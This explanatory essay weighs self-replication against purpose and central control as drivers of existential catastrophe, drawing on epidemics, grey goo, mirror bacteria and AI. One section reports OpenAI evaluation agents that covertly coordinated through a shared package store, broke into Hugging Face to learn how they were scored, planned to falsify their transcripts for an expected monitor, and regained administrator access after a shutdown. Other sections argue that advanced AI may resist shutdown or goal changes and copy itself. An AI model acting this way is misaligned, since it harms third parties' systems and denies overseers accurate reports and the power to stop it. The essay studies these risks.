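The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is easy to read too much into. In the simple model, a disease with a reproduction number of 2 that takes off infects about 80% of the population, whether an attacker starts with one case or 1,000. Starting with 1,000 makes the outbreak almost certain to take off and puts it about ten generations ahead. The final harm hardly depends on how much the attacker put in, but it is limited.

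A replicator can spread only as far as its surroundings allow, which may not be far. A worm that exploits a flaw in one version of one program can't infect machines that don't run it. A plant disease may be unable to cross an ocean. Before we can say that a replicator threatens humanity, we need to know what it needs to copy itself, how much of that there is, and what barriers lie between one supply and the next.

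Taleb and colleagues accept that oceans, deserts, mountains and differences in climate have usually kept natural disturbances from spreading worldwide, and that even the largest forest fires are small on a global scale. They worry that transport and communication have removed many of these barriers. One remedy they propose is to restore some of them so that mistakes stay local.

The limit also depends on how people respond. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, agreed with Joy that self-replication was a profound challenge, but they accused technological prophets of "tunnel vision" that leaves out the social context. Joy had considered and rejected defences against genetic engineering and robotics because he thought they would come too late and that building them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He wanted people to give up some lines of research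 instead, as the United States had given up its biological weapons.

Amodei's comparison between contagion and vaccination gives a better reason to doubt the defence. An attacker needs to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to vaccinate each person. Defenders don't always have this disadvantage, because defences can be copied too. Once a programmer has fixed a software flaw, millions of machines can download the same fix with very little extra effort. If the fix arrives in time, copying can help defenders as much as attackers. Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance of keeping up in computer security than in biology.

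### What intent still changes

The third premise is correct for identical replicators. If a terrorist and a careless technician release the same virus in the same place on the same day, it should spread the same way, at least until people learn who released it and respond differently.

In practice, attackers and careless technicians probably won't release the same virus. An attacker can look for a disease that is both contagious and deadly and release it when many people are travelling, while an accident involves whatever the laboratory was working on. Attacks could therefore be worse than accidents on average, even though a given virus spreads the same way whether or not its release was deliberate. Intent can change the harm a great deal through these choices, so "replication, not intent" is too simple a summary of the argument.

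The premise also covers only the intentions of whoever starts the process. A virus has no aims, but copies of an AI agent might keep choosing targets and adjusting their methods long after the person who launched the first one had lost control. In that case, the agent's aims would still affect the harm after the release, and copying would spread those aims along with the agent.

### From large harm to existential harm

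One objection is that the argument doesn't show that replication alone could cause human extinction. A pandemic can kill billions without ending humanity, because even with a reproduction number of 3, hundreds of millions of people would never be infected.

Norman and colleagues reply that the danger lies in repetition. They accept that humanity would very probably survive any single event of this kind, but they argue that the chance of surviving an endless series is zero. The mathematics is simple. If each event has a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

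1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

after *n* events. This is about 1% after 100 events and 63% after 10,000, and it gets closer and closer to 100%.

This reply assumes that each event could cause extinction, which is part of what it needs to prove. Repetition can turn a small chance of extinction per event into a large total chance, but only if the chance per event is above zero. If every pandemic left hundreds of millions of survivors and the population recovered before the next one, a thousand pandemics would be horrifying but wouldn't cause extinction. The total chance can also stay small if people learn from each event. If the chance per event started at one in 10,000 and halved each time, the total would never reach one in 5,000.

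Norman and colleagues give a reason to think the chance of extinction isn't zero and could be rising. When people rarely travel far, a very deadly strain tends to kill its hosts before they can pass it on, so milder strains have an advantage. Long-distance travel can weaken this advantage by taking a deadly strain to new hosts before its current hosts die. They say the world is close to a transition beyond which extinction becomes certain, but their short note contains no estimate of how close. Travel also wouldn't bring the disease to people who had cut themselves off.

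The case is stronger for replicators that don't need human hosts. A shortage of uninfected people eventually ends an ordinary epidemic, but it won't slow a replicator that doesn't depend on people. Avin and colleagues mention a virus that infects several species of fish and travels on ocean currents. Such a virus could damage the human food supply without infecting anyone, and it would spread just as well if half of humanity had already died.

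"Mirror life" is a much more extreme possibility. The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness, like a left or right glove, and scientists might one day build bacteria from the mirror-image versions. Amodei describes a worst case in which no existing organism could digest these bacteria, so they would multiply uncontrollably and crowd out all other life. Isolation would protect people much less than in an ordinary epidemic, because the bacteria wouldn't need a human carrier and could destroy the plants and animals that isolated groups lived on. None of this would require anyone to intend it.

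This reply answers the objection in principle, because it describes a way for replication to cause extinction without any purpose. It is much weaker as evidence that such a replicator will ever exist. Amodei cites a 2024 report that concluded scientists could plausibly create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades, and he stresses that both their creation and their effects are uncertain.

The reply is also weaker for AI systems that copy themselves. They run on computers rather than in human hosts, but people supply the electricity and repairs those computers need. A careless AI replicator that killed most people would probably lose the computers it ran on, unless other machines could keep them running.

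An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill anyone, however. It could be a permanent loss of control, and replicators can be very hard to remove. Taleb and colleagues argue that once modified plants have interbred with wild ones, people may be unable to remove the modified genes from the wild population. An AI replicator could be just as persistent if some copies always survived a clean-up. But persistence alone isn't a catastrophe, since people live with many weeds and viruses that they can't eradicate. To cause a permanent loss of control, the copies would have to take important decisions away from people and prevent them from ever taking them back.

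## The case that purpose or central control matters more

A worm could infect every computer on Earth without taking any decisions away from people. Proponents of the purpose view see this as the main weakness of the replication argument, because copying doesn't give a system a reason to seize control or hunt down survivors. Proponents of the central-control view object instead that some disasters become global in one or two steps without any copying. The two views also conflict, because a nuclear war that started by mistake would be a global disaster that nobody intended.

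### An opponent that looks for survivors

A pathogen gets into a sealed shelter only if somebody brings it in, but an agent could learn where the shelters are before doing anything else and then cut off their supplies. It could also disable the laboratories that would develop a treatment, or the companies that would patch computers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone. Natural disasters would rarely coincide like this, but an agent could time the second catastrophe for when people were weakest, before they had recovered from the first.

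A calculation shows how much persistence could matter. Suppose 100 isolated groups survive the first wave of a disaster, and a second wave has a 90% chance of killing each group, independently of the others. The chance that it kills all 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. Now suppose an agent can attack any surviving groups again, with the same chance of killing each one. The chance that no group is left is 37% after two attempts and 90% after three. These numbers are invented, and real survivors would learn from the first attempt and hide better. But even a very deadly process will probably miss somebody if it makes only one pass, whereas an agent can keep attacking whoever is left.

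Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a case as an agency risk even if the actor is trying to reach everyone for some other reason and kills them by accident. An agent that wanted control would have less to do than one that wanted extinction. It could ignore a submarine crew or a remote village as long as they could never challenge it, and concentrate on governments, armies and the infrastructure they depend on.

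Purpose alone, however, achieves very little. A person who wants to kill everyone but has only a knife poses no threat to the species. Those who argue that purpose matters more therefore have to explain how an agent would get the means to carry out its purpose, and for AI systems the usual explanation includes copying as one of those means.

### Copying as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. A sufficiently advanced system of any design would tend to protect itself from harm, acquire resources and stop others from changing its goals. He called these tendencies drives and expected them unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, because it can't prove theorems or run a factory once somebody switches it off.

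Copying would serve several of these drives. A copy on another machine is a backup if somebody shuts down the original, and many copies can use more computing power than one. If each copy has the same goal, the goal also survives an attempt to change it in any one of them. Unlike a virus, an agent of this kind would copy itself because it had worked out that copying was useful.

On this account, an agent copies itself because doing so serves its aim. If developers blocked every route to self-copying but left the aim in place, the agent would still have a reason to find other ways to keep running, such as persuading its operator not to retrain it or making itself too useful to switch off. If they removed the aim, the agent would have no reason to copy itself even if it could.

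There are two problems with treating the aim as the whole cause. First, a person can tell an AI system to copy itself, as Palisade Research did in its tests, so copying doesn't require a drive. Second, copying could produce the aim. If copies differ from one another, perhaps because some continue to learn, those that happen to be better at spreading will become more common. After many generations, most copies might behave as if they wanted to spread, even if the original had no such aim. Exact copies of a fixed model wouldn't change like this, so the second problem applies mainly to systems that modify themselves or their successors.

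### Large harm in a few steps

Nuclear war is a much older example for the central-control view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two ways it could end in extinction. In one, a faulty early-warning system convinces a nuclear power that it is under attack, and it launches what turns out to be a first strike. The resulting nuclear winter makes human survival impossible. In the other, a conventional war escalates until both sides deliberately use nuclear weapons. Some people survive, but civilisation never recovers, and the survivors die in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

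The paper assumes both endings to illustrate its classification and doesn't estimate how likely either is. Still, neither war involves anything that copies itself or hunts for survivors, and the war that starts with a false alarm doesn't begin with a wish to attack. If that war could cause extinction, neither replication nor purpose would be necessary for the worst outcomes.

The last decision in such a war is small compared with its effects, because other people have spent decades building the weapons and the chain of command. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suspect that this kind of leverage is most common in systems designed to concentrate power or control. Such systems leave few chances to intervene once something goes wrong, but blocking even one step can prevent most of the harm.

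Leverage can also look like a chain reaction. Stock prices sometimes jump or collapse faster than any person could react. One explanation for these "mini flash crashes" is that trading algorithms set each other off, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that a single large order accounted for most of the movement in the majority of them. Speed and automation are therefore poor evidence that something is spreading by itself.

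The clearest example from computing is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. CrowdStrike is a security company whose software runs deep inside its customers' computers and updates automatically. A faulty update disabled millions of Windows machines. No machine passed the fault on to another, so in epidemic terms its reproduction number was zero. A worm starting on one machine would have to double about 20 times to reach a million, whereas CrowdStrike sent the update directly to all the machines it disabled.

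The CrowdStrike outage shows that central distribution can match a worm for speed and reach. It is much weaker evidence about existential harm, because people got the machines working again. The update could also reach only machines running CrowdStrike's software.

An AI system with enough authority might not need to spread to other machines. Suppose a government put one system in charge of its armed forces, police and payments. The system would receive information and issue orders from one installation, so extra copies would add little to its power. If it then refused to give up control, or if its owners used it to make themselves impossible to remove, the harm could last indefinitely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a society could lose a capability it needs to survive, for example if its social structure could no longer adapt to new circumstances. A single system that prevented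 any change of government might produce such a structure.

This scenario requires people to hand over the authority first, and nobody has yet given an AI system anything close to that much. But it shows why the number of copies can be a bad guide to danger, since a thousand copies on household devices might control less than one copy in a command centre.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents bears on both views. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI published its own technical report in the same month.

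OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular flaw in its target. Some of the tasks appear to have been impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the test was scored.

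The number of agents grew when their operator, OpenAI, launched new batches. Agents on the board recruited others that were already running. According to OpenAI, the agents kept control of Hugging Face's servers with a lightweight script that fetched new commands every five seconds, while they themselves kept running where OpenAI had put them.

The attack plan did spread from agent to agent, though within a population whose size OpenAI had set. At first about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, others repeated the method, and within hours the share was above 90%. The incident therefore combines leverage in how the agents were launched with a cascade in how they joined the attack, and it fits the central-control view less neatly than the CrowdStrike outage does.

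It also gives the purpose view some support. In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared store, OpenAI closed the route they had been using and wiped their messages. When testing resumed, agents found another way to communicate within about a day. One agent with an impossible task passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. The project could therefore continue after the agent that began it ran out of resources, without that agent copying itself.

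The agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they developed ways to falsify the record. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and METR concluded that the agents could have got a perfect score by just handing in the answers. An agent that anticipates countermeasures can evidently misjudge them and waste a lot of effort.

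The agents also did not consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. This fits a commitment to a shared project better than a simple drive for self-protection. OpenAI traces much of the behavior to training that had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles and, in rare cases, for setting up unofficial ways to communicate. In its preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. Omohundro's phrase about counteracting drives would lead us to expect roughly this result, but it also suggests that these tendencies depend heavily on training and setting.

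The evidence is limited because METR had to leave most of the reading to AI systems that it described as often unreliable, and it expects that some errors remain. The agents were also trying to pass a test, not to harm people. The incident supports the claim that a narrow goal can lead to persistent, coordinated and unwanted action, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would ever try to disempower everyone.

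### What happened to grey goo

Similar arguments about copying, purpose and mass production took place in nanotechnology two decades earlier. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described machines that would build products atom by atom, and warned that such machines could be dangerous if they survived and multiplied in the wild. In a passage quoted in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and turn the biosphere to dust within days. He thought they might be impossible to stop, at least if people made no preparations.

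The idea took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in the book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets covered it, including *Omni* magazine the same year. By 2000, when Joy used it in his essay, it was one of the best-known fears about nanotechnology. Freitas gave it a more technical name, global ecophagy, and analysed how fast such replicators could consume the biosphere and what physical signs would reveal them.

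Drexler came to think that the scenario had become a distraction. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper, "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which argued that machines that don't replicate are a simpler and more efficient way to build things atom by atom. He wanted people to picture a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet, no more able to move around on its own than a printer. Since free-living replicators would be hard to design and worse at the job, nobody would have an incentive to build anything like one. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the same case for medical devices. A manufacturer can build them in a controlled place, and a doctor can inject them and later remove them. They can also be smaller and more precise if they don't carry copying machinery.

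In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) accepted that no physical law forbids runaway replication, but he thought the chief danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing for wealth and military advantage. He worried more about deliberate abuse than about an accident with a nanomachine, though he also counted the unintended consequences of those choices as part of the danger.

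This is a good argument against accidental grey goo, but it is weaker against deliberate misuse, because a person who wants destruction does have an incentive to build a replicator. Drexler partly concedes this when he says that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have been a better name for the scenario. That version is still a concern, but it depends on somebody's intent.

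The argument partly carries over to AI. A company that wants more work from a model can start more copies in its own data centre, and has no commercial reason to let the model install itself on other people's machines. Two differences weaken the comparison. First, Drexler relied on replicators being very difficult to engineer, whereas a model is a set of files that any computer can copy. Obtaining those files and finding a machine that can run them is harder, but still much easier than designing an artificial organism. Second, a nanomachine has no interests of its own, so only the builder's incentives matter. If Omohundro is right, an advanced AI system could have an incentive to copy itself that its developer doesn't share.

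### Stopping one operator or every copy

A supporter of the replication view can grant that operators are able to produce huge numbers of copies, but argue that copies that spread themselves are harder to stop. An operator who starts a million copies can stop them all from one place, which isn't possible if the copies have installed themselves on a million machines with different owners. Replication may then matter more for whether people can reverse a disaster than for how large it gets.

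If defenders remove 99.9% of a million self-replicating copies, a thousand are left. If their number doubles each generation, it will reach a million again after ten generations. If an operator had launched the copies instead, the same clean-up would leave a thousand that couldn't replicate, and the operator could shut those down too.

But defenders can also fix the weaknesses that let the copies spread. If that lowers the reproduction number (R) from 2 to 0.9, the thousand leftover copies will make about 9,000 more in total before they die out. Self-replication makes a problem permanent only if R stays above 1 somewhere that defenders can't reach, or if some copies can lie dormant until the defences weaken. A worm might manage this by luck, because some neglected machine is always still vulnerable, whereas an agent could deliberately look for such places and wait. An irreversible problem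 is therefore most plausible when a system both copies itself and acts with a purpose.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much a single point of control can help. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks some external process probably killed them. The attack had already lost most of its force when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. If the agents had been running on hijacked machines in many countries, one event at OpenAI couldn't have stopped so many of them.

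It also shows that an off switch is useful only if the person who controls it knows there is a reason to use it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier round of the same evaluation, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. When Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an AI agent, it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

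Even then, shutting everything down took several steps. OpenAI stopped the evaluations, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July, then found one more version still running and closed it on 29 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different model had found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. But these later agents were still running because OpenAI had started them, so the company could end the process without tracking down copies on strangers' computers.

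The reply therefore works well against the two computing examples, because CrowdStrike could stop sending its update and OpenAI could stop its agents, and neither company had to track down anything that was still multiplying. It works badly against nuclear war, where most of the damage could be done before anybody could stop it. That damage could be irreversible even though nothing was still spreading afterwards.

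Relying on an off switch also assumes that the operator is willing to use it. A government that used a central AI system to keep itself in power would keep others from using the switch. If the system controlled access to its data centre, or if hospitals and food supplies depended on the system, the switch might be unusable. A single installation can be as permanent as a scattered population of copies if the right people or machines defend it.

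One objection to the purpose view is that copying can remove the chance to correct a mistake. A developer may be able to delete an agent with dangerous aims while it runs only on the developer's computers. Once the agent has copied itself elsewhere, that chance may be gone, even though the aims that led it to leave are unchanged. Defenders of the purpose view can answer that an agent clever enough to understand this would look for any kind of security, and that a trusted position at the centre of a government might serve it better than a thousand hidden copies. Preventing self-copying would leave that route open, but it would still be worth doing because developers can restrict access to a model's weights today, whereas they have no reliable way to confirm its aims.

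## Engineered pandemics: how far can a pathogen go?

Infectious diseases have the longest track record of any replicator. In about 2,500 years of written records, none has come close to killing everyone, although a few killed a large share of the people alive at the time. There may be a limit, well below extinction, on how many people a pathogen can kill. But the worst natural disease might not have happened yet, or engineered diseases might be able to kill more people than natural ones. The final-size equation can't be used to decide between these possibilities, because it gives the number of people infected rather than the number who die.

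### Death tolls since 429 BC

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. Half killed fewer than about 76,000 people, but the average death toll is 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for almost three quarters of the 351 million deaths on the list. By the middle estimate, the Black Death killed 137.5 million people, or 35% of the world's population, which would be about 2.7 billion people today.

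To measure how heavy the tail is, Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. They estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, so the chance of at least *x* deaths falls in proportion to *x* to the power −1/1.62, or about −0.62. An epidemic ten times larger is then only about four times rarer. A distribution with a tail parameter above 1 has an infinite average. In practice, the average of the recorded death tolls never stabilizes, because eventually a new event is large enough to raise it again.

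An infinite average can't be right for deaths, since a disease can't kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before they fitted the curve. If H is the world population and Y is the number of deaths, the stretched value is approximately

−H × ln(1 − Y/H)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a population of 7.7 billion, this changes 137.5 million deaths to 138.7 million, so it makes little difference to anything on record. But the death of 99% of humanity becomes about 35 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. The stretched values have no upper limit, so a power law can describe them, and Cirillo and Taleb then converted the result back into real deaths. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold they got an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the record. They concluded that pandemics pose a "potentially existential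 risk for humanity".

They also checked whether errors in the historical figures could have produced the result. They randomly changed every death toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and the tail parameter was always above 1. Removing up to seven epidemics at random made little difference. But these checks don't address the shortage of very large events. The standard error of the tail parameter is 0.52, so a conventional 95% range runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, and the average would be finite at the lower end.

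Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects to the stretching itself. A power law with no limit gives some probability to death tolls larger than the world population. Stretching the scale moves this probability to just below the limit, which makes epidemics that kill nearly everyone surprisingly common. Corral calls this "unphysical" because nothing about epidemics gives us reason to expect it. One alternative he considers is cutting the power law off at the world population and spreading the leftover probability over all sizes.

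We can't determine which version is better from the recorded death tolls, because the two differ only at tolls far above the largest recorded. For a population of 8 billion, Corral's formulas give the following chances that an epidemic with more than 200,000 deaths goes on to kill a given share of humanity.

| Share of humanity killed | Stretched scale | Power law cut off at the world population |
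|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 1 in 570 | 1 in 1,300 |
| At least 90% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 10,500 |
| At least 99% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 114,000 |

The two versions give similar estimates for epidemics a little worse than the Black Death, but their estimates for near-extinction differ by a factor of about 60, entirely because they handle the upper limit differently. Corral finds that the average number of deaths also depends heavily on the choice of curve, ranging from 2.7 million to 29.9 million.

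The data may not follow a power law. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020), an earlier reanalysis of the same 72 epidemics, found that a log-normal curve fits them at least as well, and its tail eventually falls faster than any power law. The list also has large gaps. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485, its only entry is the Black Death. Smaller medieval epidemics must have happened without leaving a usable count, so the early part of the list probably overrepresents huge events.

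Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a fuller record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182 of them. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or treatments had ended, to see how diseases behave without medical intervention. They also avoided the problem of the upper limit by studying intensity, the number of deaths per year divided by the world population. Intensity has no maximum, because a disease could in principle kill everyone within a month.

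Intensity also has a heavy tail, with an exponent of 0.71, so an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times rarer. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand each year, and Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least as intense now happens about once every 400 years, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. Around 1918 the interval was 91 years, because new epidemics were starting more often. They think the rate at which new diseases emerge could triple in the coming decades, which would shorten the interval to 127 years.

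Our species has survived for around 300,000 years, which suggests that this curve bends down somewhere between the worst recorded epidemics and extinction. If the curve continued unchanged, an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone in a year would happen roughly once every 16,000 years, because it would be about 175 times as intense as the 1918 influenza and about 40 times rarer. Marani and colleagues don't make this calculation. The comparison with our survival isn't exact, because an epidemic that intense might burn out in weeks, and because for most of those 300,000 years people lived in scattered groups that a disease couldn't easily travel between.

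Disease has killed a much larger share of some large regional populations than the 35% of the world's population that died in the Black Death. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. This took several diseases and many decades, and it happened during a violent conquest. Even a 90% loss is far from extinction. If 8 billion people suffered six such losses in a row without recovering, about 8,000 would still be alive.

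ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that researchers consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the main cause of human extinction, and he knows of no credible work describing a plausible way this could happen. He thinks disease could more plausibly contribute to extinction in combination with something else.

### When disease wipes out a species

Animals provide a more direct test, because disease has helped drive some species extinct. The usual starting point is de Castro and Bolker's review, *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (2005). In the simplest models, a parasite that lives in only one species always dies out before its host does.

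Suppose each infected animal infects four others when the population is at full size, and the number of animals it meets is proportional to population size. Once three quarters of the population has died, each infected animal infects only one other. Further deaths push that number, R, below 1, and the disease dies out while some hosts are still alive. This could explain why the curve for human epidemics would bend.

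This reassurance depends on the models' assumptions, and *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) describes three ways they can fail. First, another species may carry the disease without suffering much and act as a "reservoir" that keeps infecting the vulnerable species, however rare it becomes. Second, transmission may not depend on how crowded the hosts are. Animals look for mates even when there are few of them, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a shrinking population. Third, if the population is already small, an outbreak that would normally leave some survivors may kill the last few by chance.

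Even so, extinction from disease seems to be rare. McCallum and colleagues cite a study that could attribute only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions (3.7%) to infectious disease. They think the true number is higher, because pathogens leave little evidence once a species has gone and disease often acts together with other threats such as habitat loss.

The best-documented case in mammals involves two rat species found only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean. Both were abundant in 1887. In 1899 a ship called the *Hindustan* is thought to have brought black rats to the island, and soon afterwards people saw sick native rats crawling along footpaths. By 1908 both native species were extinct. A parasitologist at the time, H. E. Durham, suspected a trypanosome, a single-celled parasite that fleas on the black rats could have carried.

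A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, tested 21 museum specimens for the parasite's DNA. They found it in six, including native rats caught after the black rats arrived. None of the three specimens from before 1899 had it. Black rats usually survive this infection, so they could have been a reservoir, and the native rats had probably never been exposed to the parasite. A native shrew, which rat trypanosomes probably couldn't infect, was still on the island in 1985.

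The evidence fits Durham's explanation well but doesn't prove it. There are only three early specimens, all from one of the two native species, while the infected native rats belonged to the other. The researchers fully confirmed only three of the six positive results in a second laboratory. Because both species are extinct, nobody can test how deadly the infection was for them. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* suggests that a cause of extinction is more believable if it has affected species repeatedly. By that standard, disease alone is a weak explanation for mammal extinctions.

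Two other cases show how a species can survive even when the simple model doesn't apply. Tasmanian devils pass on a contagious cancer by biting, often during mating, so the disease may keep spreading even as devils become rare. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* therefore warned in 2006 that the cancer might drive the species extinct, though it also said that no pathogen confined to one host was known to have done so. Since then, according to McCallum and colleagues, genes linked to resistance have quickly become more common among devils. In Hawaii, at least 12 species of land bird disappeared around the time avian malaria arrived. Several others survive only high in the mountains, where it is too cold for the disease to spread.

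The worst disease known in any group of animals is chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin infection of frogs and other amphibians. The fungus seems to have come from the Korean peninsula, and the amphibian trade spread it around the world over the past century. Scheele and colleagues (2019), cited by McCallum and colleagues, attribute more than 70 extinctions and about 500 endangered species to it, more than to any other pathogen. Critics argued in 2020 that the data and methods behind the count were deficient and that the number of affected species was still unknown. The dispute is mostly about how many species the fungus harmed, not whether it can drive a species extinct. Some species are now recovering.

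The fungus can do this because it doesn't depend on any one host. It spreads through water, tadpoles can carry it in their mouthparts, and hardier species in the same pond sustain it while a vulnerable species disappears. In this way, a replicator can keep spreading when a shortage of hosts would otherwise limit it.

Humans are in a better position than the frogs or the Christmas Island rats because there are 8 billion of us, spread across every continent, and we can work out how a disease spreads and avoid it. Marani and colleagues cite modelling which suggests that some countries would have had up to eight times as many COVID-19 deaths if they had done nothing to slow the spread. Many human diseases have animal reservoirs, which let them return to towns and farms after an outbreak ends, but that doesn't mean they would reach every isolated group and kill everyone in it.

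Evolution might also help, though less than it helps fast-breeding animals. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* compared simulated populations facing a disease with populations facing a constant stress that affected every individual. Adaptation saved the population more often when the threat was a disease, because some individuals escaped infection and kept reproducing. Human generations are too long for new resistance to spread during a pandemic, so survival would depend on whether some people were already resistant.

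### What design could change

Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and killing the host doesn't normally help them do that. Someone who designed a pathogen to kill as many people as possible might therefore make one worse than anything in the historical record. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that engineered pandemics could be "far more infectious and lethal" than natural ones, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is.

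This is a good reason not to treat the Black Death as an upper limit. It is a weaker reason to expect extinction, because a designer controls only the pathogen's initial form. As the pathogen spreads, natural selection acts on it again, and the variants that spread best take over whether or not they are as deadly as the original. A designer also couldn't know how a new disease would behave in billions of people until it was too late to correct mistakes. Even a more dangerous disease would still have to reach people on remote islands or in sealed shelters.

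A pathogen might not have to infect everyone to do permanent damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two scenarios from Gopal and colleagues (2023) in which civilisation collapses. In one, disease spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. In the other, most of humanity catches the disease before people recognise the danger. Gopal and colleagues think both would most likely involve an engineered pathogen, released accidentally or deliberately. These scenarios make a global catastrophe easier to imagine, but they would be existential only if the survivors could never recover.

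Estimates of the risk vary widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) considered the chance of extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen "extremely low" but couldn't rule it out. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. Part of the gap arises because Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse with survivors as well as extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nobody can give a robust probability.

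The case for Ord's estimate has to rest on what people might learn to make, because even the most alarming reading of past epidemics implies a much lower risk. Since 1900, about six epidemics per century have killed more than 200,000 people. Using that rate and the table above, we can roughly estimate the chance that one of them kills at least 99% of humanity as about 1 in 300 per century on the stretched scale and about 1 in 19,000 with the cut-off. Ord's figure is ten times the first and more than 600 times the second.

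In 2022, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that thousands of people could soon be able to start new pandemics, because knowledge of dangerous viruses and the skills to make them are spreading. If he is right, pandemics would become much more frequent. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, this would mainly raise *c*, the chance that a catastrophe starts. It would raise *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction, only if some of those people could make a pathogen much worse than any that has arisen naturally, or if several pandemics overlapped and exhausted the capacity to respond.

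In a series of blog essays, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who make high estimates such as Ord's haven't given enough evidence for them. Killing everyone would mean overcoming both public-health measures and geography, and he thinks it isn't enough to say that biotechnology is advancing quickly and that nobody can rule out the worst. In his view, a claim as extraordinary as a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe needs a detailed account of how that catastrophe would happen.

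People who worry about engineered pandemics can reply that a detailed public account would help anyone who wanted to cause one. This is a sensible reason to keep some details secret, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the estimates for mistakes. Those who worry can also reply that history is a poor guide to a new technology, just as wars before 1945 were a poor guide to nuclear weapons. That is true, and it is a reason to be uncertain, but it supports a low estimate with wide error bars about as well as it supports a high one. A risk far below 1 in 30 would still justify spending a lot on prevention, since even a repeat of the 1918 flu would kill tens of millions of people.

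### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are the most serious challenge to the idea of a ceiling because they wouldn't depend on human hosts. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the group thought mirror bacteria would probably resist the organisms that normally eat bacteria and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The group warned that the bacteria could invade new environments and cause deadly infections on an unprecedented scale.

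If they are right, mirror bacteria would resemble the chytrid fungus in the ways that matter most for extinction. The bacteria would survive outside their hosts, infect many species, and encounter immune systems that had never evolved to fight them.

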